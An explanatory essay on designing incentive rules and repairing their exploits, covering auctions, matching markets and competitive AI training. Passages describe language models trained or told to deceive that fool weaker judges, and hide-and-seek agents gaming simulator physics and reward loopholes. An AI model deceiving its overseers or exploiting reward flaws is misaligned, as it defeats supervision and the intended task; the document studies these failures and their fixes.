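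Besides the honest equilibrium, the example also has one in which one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, whatever they see. Neither gains by changing its own report, but the designer always asks for action 0 and is wrong half the time. The agents could also collude by always reporting H. Each would then score 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest, although either could score even higher by switching to L. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work.

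### Peer scoring of language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a version of peer scoring on language models. The designer does not need to know what the models believe, because another language model, the expert, estimates the probability that model B would give the answer it gave. The expert makes this estimate before and after it reads model A's answer to the same question. A's score is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. If reading A's answer raises the estimate from 1% to 4%, for example, A scores log 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that an honest, well-informed answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes, more than an invented answer does.

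Provably, honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start from the same beliefs, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts from the same population.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then ranked new answers by peer score and trained the model on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This training restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters restored less of it.

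Judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked when the model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer by itself, so it relies more on what it reads, which makes the difference between helpful and misleading answers larger.

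The results were worse in other conditions. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. It was −0.56 in general knowledge, where training on the scores might do harm. A larger expert could also do worse. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, its scores had a correlation of −0.16 with the correctness of individual answers, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size. In a group of four models with an expert of this size, honest models outscored a single deceiver, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were.

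These experiments are encouraging, but they are a weak test of the scoring rule. Most of the deceptive models were following an instruction to deceive, not trying to score well. The training also used a fixed set of answers, so the model could not search for new answers that would fool the expert, as an agent in competitive training could.

### Using the gap between two agents to cancel their biases

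Bergemann and colleagues also show how a designer can compare agents' actions instead of the reports used in peer scoring. Two agents observe the right action *θ* and choose actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the same time. The designer wants both actions to equal *θ*, but each agent prefers *θ* plus its own bias, *b*₁ or *b*₂, and loses the squared distance from that point.

The designer does not know the agents' biases but knows a curve on which they lie, such as *b*₂ = −3*b*₁. The curve must slope downward and pass through the origin, so the biases always have opposite signs. The agents know the curve too, so each can work out the other's bias from its own.

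Penalizing disagreement alone would not work. With biases of 0.2 and −0.6, a heavy penalty would lead both agents to agree on the wrong action, close to *θ* − 0.2, the midpoint between their preferred actions.

The designer can instead estimate the biases from the gap between the actions, *D* = *a*₂ − *a*₁. It picks a small number *η* and estimates *b*₂ − *b*₁ as *D*/*η*. Only one point (*e*₁, *e*₂) on the curve satisfies *e*₂ − *e*₁ = *D*/*η*, and its coordinates are the designer's estimates of the two biases.

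Each agent's reward depends only on *D*. Let *r*₁′ and *r*₂′ be the rates at which the two rewards change as *D* grows. Raising *a*₁ slightly reduces *D* by the same amount, and at agent 1's best choice the effects on its own payoff and on its reward balance, which gives *a*₁ − *θ* = *b*₁ − *r*₁′/2. For agent 2 the sign changes, so *a*₂ − *θ* = *b*₂ + *r*₂′/2. The designer sets *r*₁′ = 2*e*₁ + *D* and *r*₂′ = −2*e*₂ + *D*, so that

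*a*₁ − *θ* = *b*₁ − *e*₁ − *D*/2

*a*₂ − *θ* = *b*₂ − *e*₂ + *D*/2.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *D* = *η*(*b*₂ − *b*₁) on both sides, so *e*₂ − *e*₁ = *b*₂ − *b*₁. The estimated difference is correct, and since only one point on the curve has that difference, both estimates are correct too. The biases cancel, leaving errors of −*D*/2 and *D*/2.

With biases of 0.2 and −0.6 and *η* = 0.1, the gap is −0.08, and the agents choose *θ* + 0.04 and *θ* − 0.04. A smaller *η* brings them closer. This is the only equilibrium, so the agents cannot settle on a worse one.

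But the result depends heavily on the curve. Suppose both agents have a bias of 0.3 and each knows the other's bias. The difference between their biases is zero, so the designer estimates both biases as zero, and both agents choose *θ* + 0.3. Because their choices agree perfectly, the designer has no sign that anything is wrong. Two copies of one model could easily share a bias like this. Bergemann and colleagues describe the case where the biases may lie anywhere as an open problem.

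### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Trainers often want to add rewards simply to speed up learning. A soccer agent may play for a long time before it scores a goal and earns anything, so trainers give smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Agents can exploit these rewards. If an agent earns a point whenever it brings the ball into the opponents' half, it may earn more by repeatedly crossing the halfway line with the ball than by scoring.

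In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. When the game moves from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives the extra reward

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Over a game that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, and so on to *s*ₙ, the extra rewards add up to

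[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent did. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the ranking of all policies is also unchanged.

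For example, suppose the agent's own half has a potential of 2, the opponents' half 4 and the end of the game 0, with γ = 0.9. Moving forward then earns 1.6, moving back loses 2.2, and ending the game from the opponents' half loses 4. An agent that starts in its own half, moves forward and finishes gets 1.6 − 0.9 × 4 = −2. If it moves back and forward once more before finishing, it still gets 1.6 − 1.98 + 1.296 − 2.916 = −2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop may still earn a reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

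*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the result to games in which each agent may have its own potential. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes an agent's payoff by the same amount whichever policy it uses, so its best responses don't change. The equilibria don't change either, because in an equilibrium every agent is playing a best response to the others. *ARMS* (2026) applies this reasoning about equilibria to any reward change that preserves every agent's best responses.

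Lu and colleagues also prove that any added reward that depends only on the old and new states but does not have this form changes the equilibria of some game. For example, if the bonuses on a roundabout route add up to 1 more than those on the direct route, the agent would take the roundabout route even in a game where the direct route is otherwise worth 0.5 more.

With shaping of this kind, whatever behavior was best under the original rewards stays best, even if it is an exploit. Shaping can also affect which equilibrium the agents learn, because it preserves, in Garrido-Merchán's words, "the set, not the selection" of equilibria. To remove an exploit that the original rewards encourage, a designer needs rewards that change the equilibria.

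Garrido-Merchán gives road tolls as an example. Drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and another that takes *x* hours when a share *x* of them use it. Since the second road is never slower, they all take it and spend an hour driving. If they split evenly, the average travel time would be 0.75 hours. With a toll equivalent to *x* hours, the second road's time and toll add up to 2*x* hours. This equals the first road's one hour when half the drivers use each road, so they split evenly.

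### Testing the assumptions

Peer scoring may need very large rewards. If the two types' beliefs in the example differed by 0.01 in each probability instead of 1/3, telling the truth would raise the score by only 0.0002. The designer would have to multiply the scores by 5,000 to offset a gain of 1 from lying. Scaling the scores this way has no effect in some training methods. For example, Qiu and colleagues trained their model only on which of two answers had scored higher, which scaling would not have changed.

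Designers may also have only a few reward values available. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) examines when a designer can make a chosen pair of actions the only equilibrium using a fixed list of rewards. The designer can't do this with only wins and losses in a two-player game where one player's win is the other's loss. If the chosen pair is an equilibrium, the losing player must also lose with every other action, or it would switch. But then each of those actions also forms an equilibrium with the winner's action. Adding a draw solves this, because the designer can make the chosen pair a draw and have either player lose if they alone switch.

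The designer's need to know the agents' beliefs is a more serious problem. The scores in the example are based on the assumption that an agent that sees H assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other agent having seen H. If it assigns more than 5/6, it expects a higher score from reporting L. Vickrey's auction doesn't have this problem because honest bidding is best whatever the bidders believe. Bergemann and colleagues present their result as a benchmark and say that they also want mechanisms that depend less on the details of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues use an expert model, so the designer doesn't need to know beliefs in advance, but the scores then depend on the quality of the expert's predictions.

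Peer scoring and coupled rewards also work only if the agents reach the intended equilibrium, and agents that learn by trial and error may not reach it.

The hardest assumption to meet in training is that preferences exist before the mechanism does. The designer in the peer-scoring example deducts 1 whenever it asks for action 1, to cancel the agents' liking for that action. Suppose that training with these rewards removes the liking. Action 1 now costs an agent 1 and brings it nothing. An agent that sees H expects 5/9 − 2/3 = −1/9 from honesty, because the other agent will report H two thirds of the time and the designer will then ask for action 1. Reporting L brings 1/3. The rule that made honesty best for the original agent makes lying best for the agent it has trained. The designer could multiply the scores by more than 3 to restore honesty, but only if it knew that the preferences had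 changed. (Trainers may also change preferences on purpose, for instance by adding penalties to the training objective, which belongs to the fourth view.)

The theory therefore suits a finished model better than one still in training. Even then, a reward influences a finished model only if the model is disposed to seek it, whereas a cap on permissions limits what the model can do either way.

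## Second view: expect rules to be exploited, watch play and repair them

People who hold the second view use the same theory of incentives but expect it to be incomplete. A proof covers only the actions and payoffs in the model, and participants may find a profitable move outside it. Designers therefore use the theory to write a first draft of the rules, then correct it through experiments, simulations and experience with real participants.

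Roth compares this work to building suspension bridges. Engineers start from the simplest model, in which gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. But they also have to deal with wind, water, soil and metal, and they often have to test a design because they can't solve the equations. Roth also helped bring a strategy-proof rule to Boston's schools, so a designer can hold both views.

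Klemperer advised the British government on its auction of mobile phone licenses. In *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), he argues that most auction theory is of secondary importance in practice because it assumes a fixed number of bidders who compete with one another. Real auctions mostly fail because bidders collude or too few turn up.

A careless detail can also ruin a sale. In 2000, Turkey sold two telecom licenses in sequence and set the selling price of the first as the minimum price for the second. One firm bid far more for the first license than it would have been worth if a rival held the second. No rival would pay that much for the second license, so the winner had no competitor.

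### Early spectrum auctions

Phone companies and broadcasters need licenses to transmit on particular radio frequencies. The United States gave these licenses away for most of the twentieth century, until Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1993 to auction them. By then, other countries had made mistakes that the FCC could learn from.

New Zealand's 1990 license sale used Vickrey's second-price rule, under which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. One winner bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The auction worked as intended and nobody exploited its rules, but there was almost no competition for the license and the government had set no minimum price. A minimum of NZ$1 million would have raised the payment to that amount. Bidders would still have had no reason to misstate what the license was worth to them, because a minimum price works like one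 more rival bid.

Even then, the public would have seen that the winner was willing to pay NZ$6 million more. Klemperer (2002) notes in another essay that economically unimportant distinctions may matter politically. The American designers chose to make winners pay their own bids, partly to avoid this embarrassment. New Zealand switched from tenders to auctions in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

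Australia sold two satellite television licenses by sealed bids, and winners were to pay what they had bid. A winner could withdraw without penalty, and the next-highest bid would then win. Roth describes how a newcomer to the industry submitted the highest bid, the next highest, and so on. It then withdrew its winning bids one at a time until it bought both licenses for far less than it had first offered.

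The FCC's rules therefore required a deposit and made a bidder who withdrew pay the difference between its bid and the final price. A bidder that withdraws a bid of $10 million and then buys the license with its own lower bid of $7 million owes a further $3 million, so it gains nothing.

The FCC also had to consider that a license could be worth more to a company that held the neighboring one. Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who were advising phone companies, proposed selling all the licenses at once in an auction with many rounds. Anyone could raise the bid on any license, and bidding stayed open on all of them until nobody wanted to bid higher. This let bidders see what others thought the licenses were worth and switch to a different combination if prices rose. Milgrom and Wilson received the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for their work on auctions, which Teytelboym, Li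 and colleagues (2021) review.

An open auction gives each bidder a reason to wait, because it can learn from the others' bids without revealing anything itself. If everyone waits, nobody learns anything and the auction drags on. Milgrom and Wilson's answer was an activity rule. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, give the formula:

eligibility in the next round = the smaller of (current eligibility) and (current activity ÷ required percentage).

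Eligibility is the total size of the licenses a bidder may bid on, measured by population and bandwidth. Activity is the total size of those on which it is already the highest bidder or makes a new bid. Suppose a bidder is eligible for 100 units and must be active on 80% of them, but is active on only 60. Its eligibility drops to 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75, and it can't get the lost 25 units back. In the 1995–96 auction, the FCC raised the required percentage from 60% to 80% and then 95%, so a bidder that held back lost more eligibility as the auction went on.

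Bidders obeyed the rule but still hid their plans by bidding on licenses they did not want. A consultant to the phone company GTE later described how its team did this in an early auction. The practice, known as parking, is nearly free when prices start at zero. The FCC later introduced minimum opening bids, which made parking riskier because the bidder could get stuck with the license at a substantial price.

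### Messages in the last three digits

In the FCC's 1996–97 spectrum auction, bidders could bid any whole number of dollars above the minimum. Bids often ran to six or seven figures, so changing the last three digits cost almost nothing. The FCC had also given each local market a number of up to three digits. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, document how some bidders ended their bids with these market numbers.

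US West and McLeod both wanted a license in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod was also the highest bidder for a license in Waterloo, Iowa, which US West had shown no interest in.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo |
|---|---|---|
| **58** | McLeod bids $795,000 | McLeod leads with $287,000 |
| **59** | US West bids $875,000 | US West bids $313,378 |
| **60** | No new bid | McLeod bids $345,000 |
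| **62** | McLeod bids $963,000 | No new bid |
| **64** | US West bids $1,059,000 | No new bid |

US West used its bid for Waterloo to tell McLeod that the bid was punishment for competing in market 378. In round 64, US West also bid $62,378 for another Iowa license that McLeod had been winning. McLeod then gave up on Rochester. It outbid US West for both Iowa licenses, so the threats cost US West nothing.

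Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for similar episodes and found 37, of which 19 succeeded. Only six of the 153 bidders regularly sent such signals, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, weighted by population. In the two blocks of licenses open to companies of any size, these six paid $2.52 per inhabitant, while the other bidders paid $4.34. The two groups paid almost the same in a third block, which the FCC had reserved for small firms and where there was more competition.

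It is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to signaling. Sprint, a large company that did not signal, paid unusually high prices, and without it the others' average falls to $3.58. The licenses bidders won right after signaling were not noticeably cheap, and the estimated loss on them was only $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But bidders punish each other mainly over licenses both badly want, and a credible threat can keep prices low elsewhere without being carried out. Cramton and Schwartz therefore suspect the indirect losses were large.

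The FCC moved to fine one of the bidders, Mercury, $650,000. In 1997 it also changed the bidding form so that bidders could only choose from preset amounts, which left no digits free for messages. In later auctions the menu typically had nine amounts for each license, starting at the minimum bid. The FCC also limited withdrawals, because bidders had used them as signals.

### Signals without a code

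Bidders can send each other messages without encoding them in the spare digits of a bid. In 1999, Germany auctioned ten similar blocks of spectrum and required each new bid to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising 18.18 million by 10% gives almost exactly 20 million. Mannesmann's only serious rival, T-Mobil, concluded that it could have the first five blocks for 20 million if it left the other five alone. It bid accordingly, and the auction ended after two rounds. One of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer".

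Accepting such a split was in each company's own interest. Suppose two firms each want both of two identical licenses, worth 8 million each to one firm and 6 million each to the other. If they compete for both, the price of each rises to 6 million, where the weaker firm drops out, and the stronger one makes a profit of 2 × (8 − 6) = 4 million. If they stop near zero with one license each, the stronger firm makes about 8 million and the weaker one about 6 million. Either firm could break the arrangement by bidding again, but the other would see the bid and respond.

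Retaliation continued in the United States too. Bajari and Yeo describe how T-Mobile lost its lead in Hawaii to a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, in the 2006 auction. T-Mobile then retook Hawaii and, in the same round, made its only bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

In its 2008 auction, the FCC hid bidders' identities until the auction was over, which made it much harder for bidders to know whom to punish. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, apparent retaliation fell from 38 episodes in 2006 to 17 in 2008, although bidders made more than twice as many bids in 2008. Most of those 17 were probably coincidences, since bidders could not see who had outbid them, and some of the 38 may have been too. The licenses and companies also differed between the two auctions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

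Klemperer recommends a bigger change for markets with a few strong companies. In what he calls an Anglo-Dutch auction, bidding for one item is open until two bidders are left. Each then makes a final sealed bid, and the winner pays what it bid. A firm can break a collusive agreement in the last round without fear of retaliation. Weaker firms also have more reason to take part, because a strong firm that wants a bargain will bid less than the item is worth to it and may lose.

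Britain planned an auction of this kind for its 2000 sale, when it expected to offer four licenses and already had four mobile operators. When a fifth license became available, the government switched to an ordinary open auction. No company could win more than one license, so at least one license had to go to a newcomer. Nine newcomers took part, and the sale raised £22.5 billion.

The Netherlands then copied the British rules, although it had five licenses and five existing operators. Only one newcomer, Versatel, competed with them, and it quit after one of the operators, Telfort, threatened to sue it for damages if it kept bidding. The Dutch sale raised about 170 euros per inhabitant, compared with more than 600 in Britain. Investors had become less optimistic by then, but Germany still raised more than 600 euros per inhabitant a few weeks later. The British rules had worked because of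 the number of licenses and operators in Britain, which the Dutch designers did not take into account.

### Search advertising

Search engines auction the ad slots next to their results. In the late 1990s, a company called GoTo, later renamed Overture, began holding a separate auction for each search term. Advertisers bid per click. The highest bidder got the top slot, the next highest got the slot below, and each paid its own bid. This resembled a first-price auction, except that advertisers could see the current bids and change their own at any time.

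Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz explained in 2007 why these auctions never stabilized. Suppose the top place gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C.

C will bid no more than $2, so B can hold second place with $2.01 and A can hold the top with $2.02. But B would rather pay $2.03 for the top place, which brings it 200 × $1.97 = $394 an hour instead of 100 × $1.99 = $199. A answers with $2.04, and they keep outbidding each other until A reaches $3.00. Bidding $3.01 would bring B only $198 an hour, so B drops back to $2.01. A then drops to $2.02, and the cycle starts again.

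Edelman and Ostrovsky found a sawtooth pattern in Overture's bids from 2002, in which the price climbed in small steps and then fell suddenly. Advertisers had a reason to buy software that changed their bids automatically, and the search engine's income depended partly on how fast advertisers reacted.

In 2002, Google introduced a rule under which each advertiser pays roughly the bid of the advertiser ranked below it. If all three in the example bid their values, A pays $4 per click and B pays $2. A has no reason to lower its bid in small steps, because its own bid no longer sets its price. Overture later adopted a similar rule.

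This auction isn't strategy-proof, although it looks like Vickrey's. Suppose second place gets 190 clicks instead of 100. With honest bids, A earns 200 × $6 = $1,200 an hour in first place. If A bids $3, it falls to second place, pays $2 per click and earns 190 × $8 = $1,520.

Under VCG, A would pay what the other advertisers lose because of it. B loses 10 clicks worth $40 and C loses 190 clicks worth $380, so A would pay $420 an hour for the top place. It would earn $1,580 there, more than the $1,520 it would earn in second place. Google's rule stopped the cycles but did not make honest bidding the best choice. Edelman and colleagues proved that Google's rule has an equilibrium with the same places and payments as VCG, but advertisers have to find it themselves.

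### The residency match

American hospitals had been hiring doctors earlier and earlier until 1945, when the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and reference letters until a set date. Hospitals could no longer learn much about students before that date, and hiring returned to the final year of medical school.

The change caused a new problem. A student who had an offer from one hospital and was on the waiting list of a better one would hold the offer until the deadline. If the student then turned it down, the hospital's next choice had often already accepted a job elsewhere. Roth describes how hospitals responded by demanding immediate answers, before students could find out what else was available. Students made rushed decisions, and some broke their promises when a better offer arrived.

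After several failed attempts to fix the deadlines, the medical profession set up the central match. It dropped the first algorithm after a brief trial because of the incentives that algorithm created. The replacement was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers, and it came about a decade before Gale and Shapley published the idea.

By the 1970s, more students were marrying classmates and looking for two jobs in the same city. Each couple in the match named a "leading member". The match placed that person first, then looked for a nearby job for the other. Suppose a couple most wanted two particular jobs in Boston, and next preferred two in New York. The leading member might get the desired Boston job while the other got a bad one there. If the New York hospitals preferred the couple to the people they had been assigned, the couple and those hospitals would all gain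 by ignoring the match. Many couples made their own arrangements.

From 1983, couples could rank pairs of jobs, and many returned. However, Roth had found that there may be no stable matching when couples take part. Suppose City Hospital and Lake Hospital have one job each. Dana and Eli are a couple who will accept jobs only if Dana gets the one at City and Eli gets the one at Lake. Finn is single and prefers City to Lake. City prefers Dana to Finn, and Lake prefers Finn to Eli.

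- If the couple has both jobs, Lake would rather hire Finn, and Finn would rather work there than nowhere.
- If Finn is at Lake, the couple takes neither job, and Finn would rather move to the empty one at City.
- If Finn is at City, that hospital would rather hire Dana, and Lake has a free job for Eli. The couple then has both jobs, as at the start.

In the mid-1990s, student groups suspected that the match favored hospitals, and some people advised students to misreport their preferences. In 1995, the match's board hired Roth to redesign the match. According to *How to Build an Institution* (van Basshuysen, 2020), the board wanted the new design to give participants good reason to accept their matches, make the results as favorable to applicants as possible, and leave little room for strategic behavior.

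Roth and Elliott Peranson built an algorithm that starts like deferred acceptance with applicants making the offers. It places single applicants first and then adds couples. When one partner loses a place, the other may have to give one up too, and the hospital the partner leaves may now prefer someone it rejected earlier. The algorithm puts that hospital on a list to check again and gives the applicants it would now prefer another chance. There is no proof that this process always ends, since a stable matching may not exist.

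Roth and Peranson therefore tested it on the preference lists from earlier years. It always found a stable matching. Changing the order in which it handled applicants changed about one match in 10,000. Switching between offers made by applicants and offers made by hospitals affected only 14 to 21 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year. Roth (1999), in *Game Theory as a Tool for Market Design*, adds that when applicants made the offers, at most nine of them in any of those years could have gained by submitting a different list.

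These figures could have been misleading if participants had already learned to game the old match, because their lists would then hide the opportunities for strategy that the test was meant to find. To check, Roth and Peranson simulated simple markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. With 1,000 employers and 1,000 workers who all ranked one another at random, over 90% of workers got different jobs in different stable matchings. But real applicants rank only places where they have interviewed, usually fewer than 15. When the simulated workers also had short lists, the differences almost disappeared as the market grew. The small numbers in the real data were therefore what one would expect from honest lists.

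The designers could honestly tell students to list their true preferences, because almost nobody could gain by doing otherwise and nobody could tell in advance who the exceptions were.

### Five kinds of repair

The repairs in these markets fall into five kinds, each with its own cost:

| Repair | Examples | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove an action** | Preset bid amounts, limits on withdrawals | Honest participants lose the action too |
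| **Show less information** | Hidden bidder identities, withheld transcripts | Participants know less when they decide |
| **Change the payment** | Google's next-price rule | A different exploit may become profitable |
| **Change the timing** | The activity rule, matching all doctors at once | Participants must commit when it may not suit them |
| **Penalize** | Charges for withdrawing bids | The penalty must be large enough and enforceable |

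One reason for holding an open auction was to let bidders learn from one another, and showing them less information works against that. Some companies also objected to the anonymous auction of 2008 because smaller bidders relied on their rivals' identities to reassure investors that a license was worth its price.

Search engines stopped charging advertisers their own bids to end the price cycles, while Britain's electricity regulator introduced pay-your-bid rules in 2001 to make collusion harder. Under the old rules, one price applied to all trades, which Klemperer explains can help bidders collude. When bidders are buying, each can bid a very high price for almost all of its agreed share and a low price for the rest. As long as they keep to their shares, everyone pays the low price. A bidder who wants more must outbid the others' high prices and then pay that much for everything. If bidders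 pay their own bids, the high bids cost them money even when nobody breaks the agreement. However, small firms may stay away from a pay-your-bid market because they need to know more about their rivals to bid well.

Timing rules can change behavior even when everything else stays the same. Roth and his colleagues compared auctions on eBay, which ended at a fixed time, with those on Amazon, which continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bidders on eBay waited until the last moments to bid far more often. The difference also appeared in a laboratory experiment where the goods were the same and the researchers assigned bidders to the two rules at random.

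Penalties may fail because nobody is willing to impose them. The Dutch government did not investigate Telfort's threat. The auction had only one more bidder than could win, so excluding an offender would have ended it immediately. Klemperer thinks that only a fine of hundreds of millions of euros or more might have deterred such behavior. A penalty may also be too small. Oliver reported in the *New Zealand Herald* on a later spectrum auction in which new rules punished bidders for withdrawing bids to push prices down. On the day the auction resumed, total bids still fell from NZ$144 million to NZ$129 million, mainly because one company withdrew NZ$11 million of bids.

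### Looking for exploits before launch

Designers can find some exploits before a market opens by hiring people to play in a small version of it. Participants keep some of what they earn, so they have a reason to look for profitable strategies. Kagel and Roth's comparison of the Newcastle and Edinburgh rules worked this way. Six people played employers and six played workers, and each could earn $4 to $16 from a match. Agreeing one period early cost each side $1, and agreeing two periods early cost $2. After ten rounds without a central match, Kagel and Roth introduced one of the two rules for fifteen more.

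For the first five rounds after the change, people made about the same number of early deals under both rules. Early deals later declined under Edinburgh's rule, but Newcastle's rule had not reduced them by the end. A shorter trial would not have shown the difference, because participants needed time to learn which rule made it safe to wait.

Laboratory trials also helped the FCC decide whether to allow bids on packages of licenses. Suppose two licenses are worth $100 million each to a company that gets both, but only $50 million each on their own. If it bids $80 million for each and wins only one, it loses $30 million. A package bid removes this risk but creates other problems. If a national company offers $10 million for two regional licenses, two local firms that value them at $6 million each could together outbid it. But each would prefer the other to raise its bid, so the national company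 may win. Bidders could also get around the activity rule by parking their bids on packages that had little chance of winning.

In one experiment, the auction without packages became less efficient as combinations grew more valuable. The auction with packages was largely unaffected but took many more rounds. The FCC's first rules for package bidding, drawn up in 2000 and 2001, allowed each bidder at most 12 packages, partly to limit parking. The designers made this repair before anyone had used the exploit in a real auction.

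van Basshuysen explains why trials like these can find problems that theory misses. A model usually isolates one effect, while a laboratory auction shows how several work together. But hired participants have only a few hours and a few dollars at stake, whereas a phone company can pay experts for months to study the rules. The FCC benefited from some of this expertise by publishing its proposals and asking for comments. Many potential bidders hired game theorists to respond, and each had a reason to point out weaknesses that would help its rivals.

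Designers can also test rules with simulated participants. Utku Ünver repeated the comparison of matching rules using genetic algorithms instead of people. These programs try many strategies, keep the ones that earn the most, and vary them to produce new ones. Roth reports that when the programs could choose from a wide range of strategies, they sometimes learned to manipulate the unstable rules more thoroughly than people had.

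## Finding and repairing exploits in competitive training

Trainers of AI agents also watch play and repair the rules, but they can do it much faster than auction designers. The FCC had to wait for its next auction to see whether a repair had worked, whereas learning agents can play tens of millions of games in a day.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the OpenAI project in which agents learned to ride on boxes. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

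A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and no agent gets a reward. After that, hiders get a reward of 1 when all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area, a square 18 meters wide, gets −10.

There is no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned to use them anyway, because each team's success gave the other a reason to try something new:

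| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| **Running away and chasing** | Both | From the start |
| **Building forts out of boxes and walls** | Hiders | About 25 million |
| **Climbing into the forts with ramps** | Seekers | About 100 million |
| **Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena** | Hiders | About 110 million |
| **Box surfing** | Seekers | About 380 million |
| **Locking all the boxes before building a fort** | Hiders | About 458 million |

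The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and colleagues had thought that no new strategies would emerge after the ramps were locked, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

Box surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulation allows this even when the agent is not on the ground. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and pushes itself along, and the box moves with it. The seeker rides the box to the fort and jumps in.

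The researchers could have stopped this by letting agents push only while standing on the ground. They left it in, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes. In competitive training, an opponent sometimes deals with an exploit before the designer does. But the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defense, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

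Whether box surfing was a problem depends on the designer's goal. The project's aim was to see how complex strategies could emerge from simple rules, and surfing was a striking example. But the paper lists it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, and describes a need for methods of building environments without such behavior.

### Exploits of the physics engine

When OpenAI announced the project, it wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub reproduces the examples from that announcement. Some hiders exploited the way the simulation handled contact between objects to remove the ramps from the play area. Some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a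 box and ran away with it endlessly.

The −10 reward makes running away unprofitable. This penalty is easier to enforce than the FCC's penalty for withdrawing a bid because the program applies it every time. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for taking objects outside, which would discourage them from removing the ramps.

A penalty does little if it applies to the wrong action. In another version of the game, the arena held 50 food pellets. Each pellet a seeker collected added 3 to the seekers' reward and subtracted 3 from the hiders'. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

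This version already penalized hiders by 1 for going too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. The hiders learned the trap after about 70 billion samples of experience with this penalty, 35 billion when the researchers removed it, and 140 billion when they applied it throughout the game. In the last case, the hiders stayed near the center and used a long box to push the seekers from a distance. Under all three rules, hiders could move seekers who couldn't resist. Keeping the seekers out of the arena until the preparation phase ended would have prevented this.

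### What larger scale changed

The amount of computing power affected which strategies appeared. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience the training algorithm uses for each update. With the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, agents learned to lock the ramps in 34 hours. Halving the batch slowed training but barely changed the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents did not reach that stage within the allotted number of games.

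The agents also developed more strategies when the games varied more. All six strategies appeared when the numbers of agents and boxes, the starting positions and the walls changed from game to game. Without walls, only four appeared. When the researchers also kept the teams, boxes and starting positions the same in every game, only the first two appeared.

This makes it hard for a designer to find exploits before launch. A small training run in a simple arena would have shown only hiders building forts, and the designer might have concluded that the rules were sound.

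Agents that already know about the world may need far fewer games. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report by MirroS, returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI model playing both the hider and the seeker. The hider prepares the scene, then the seeker takes over. Both see only first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its own play and adds written lessons to a "playbook" that it consults in the next round.

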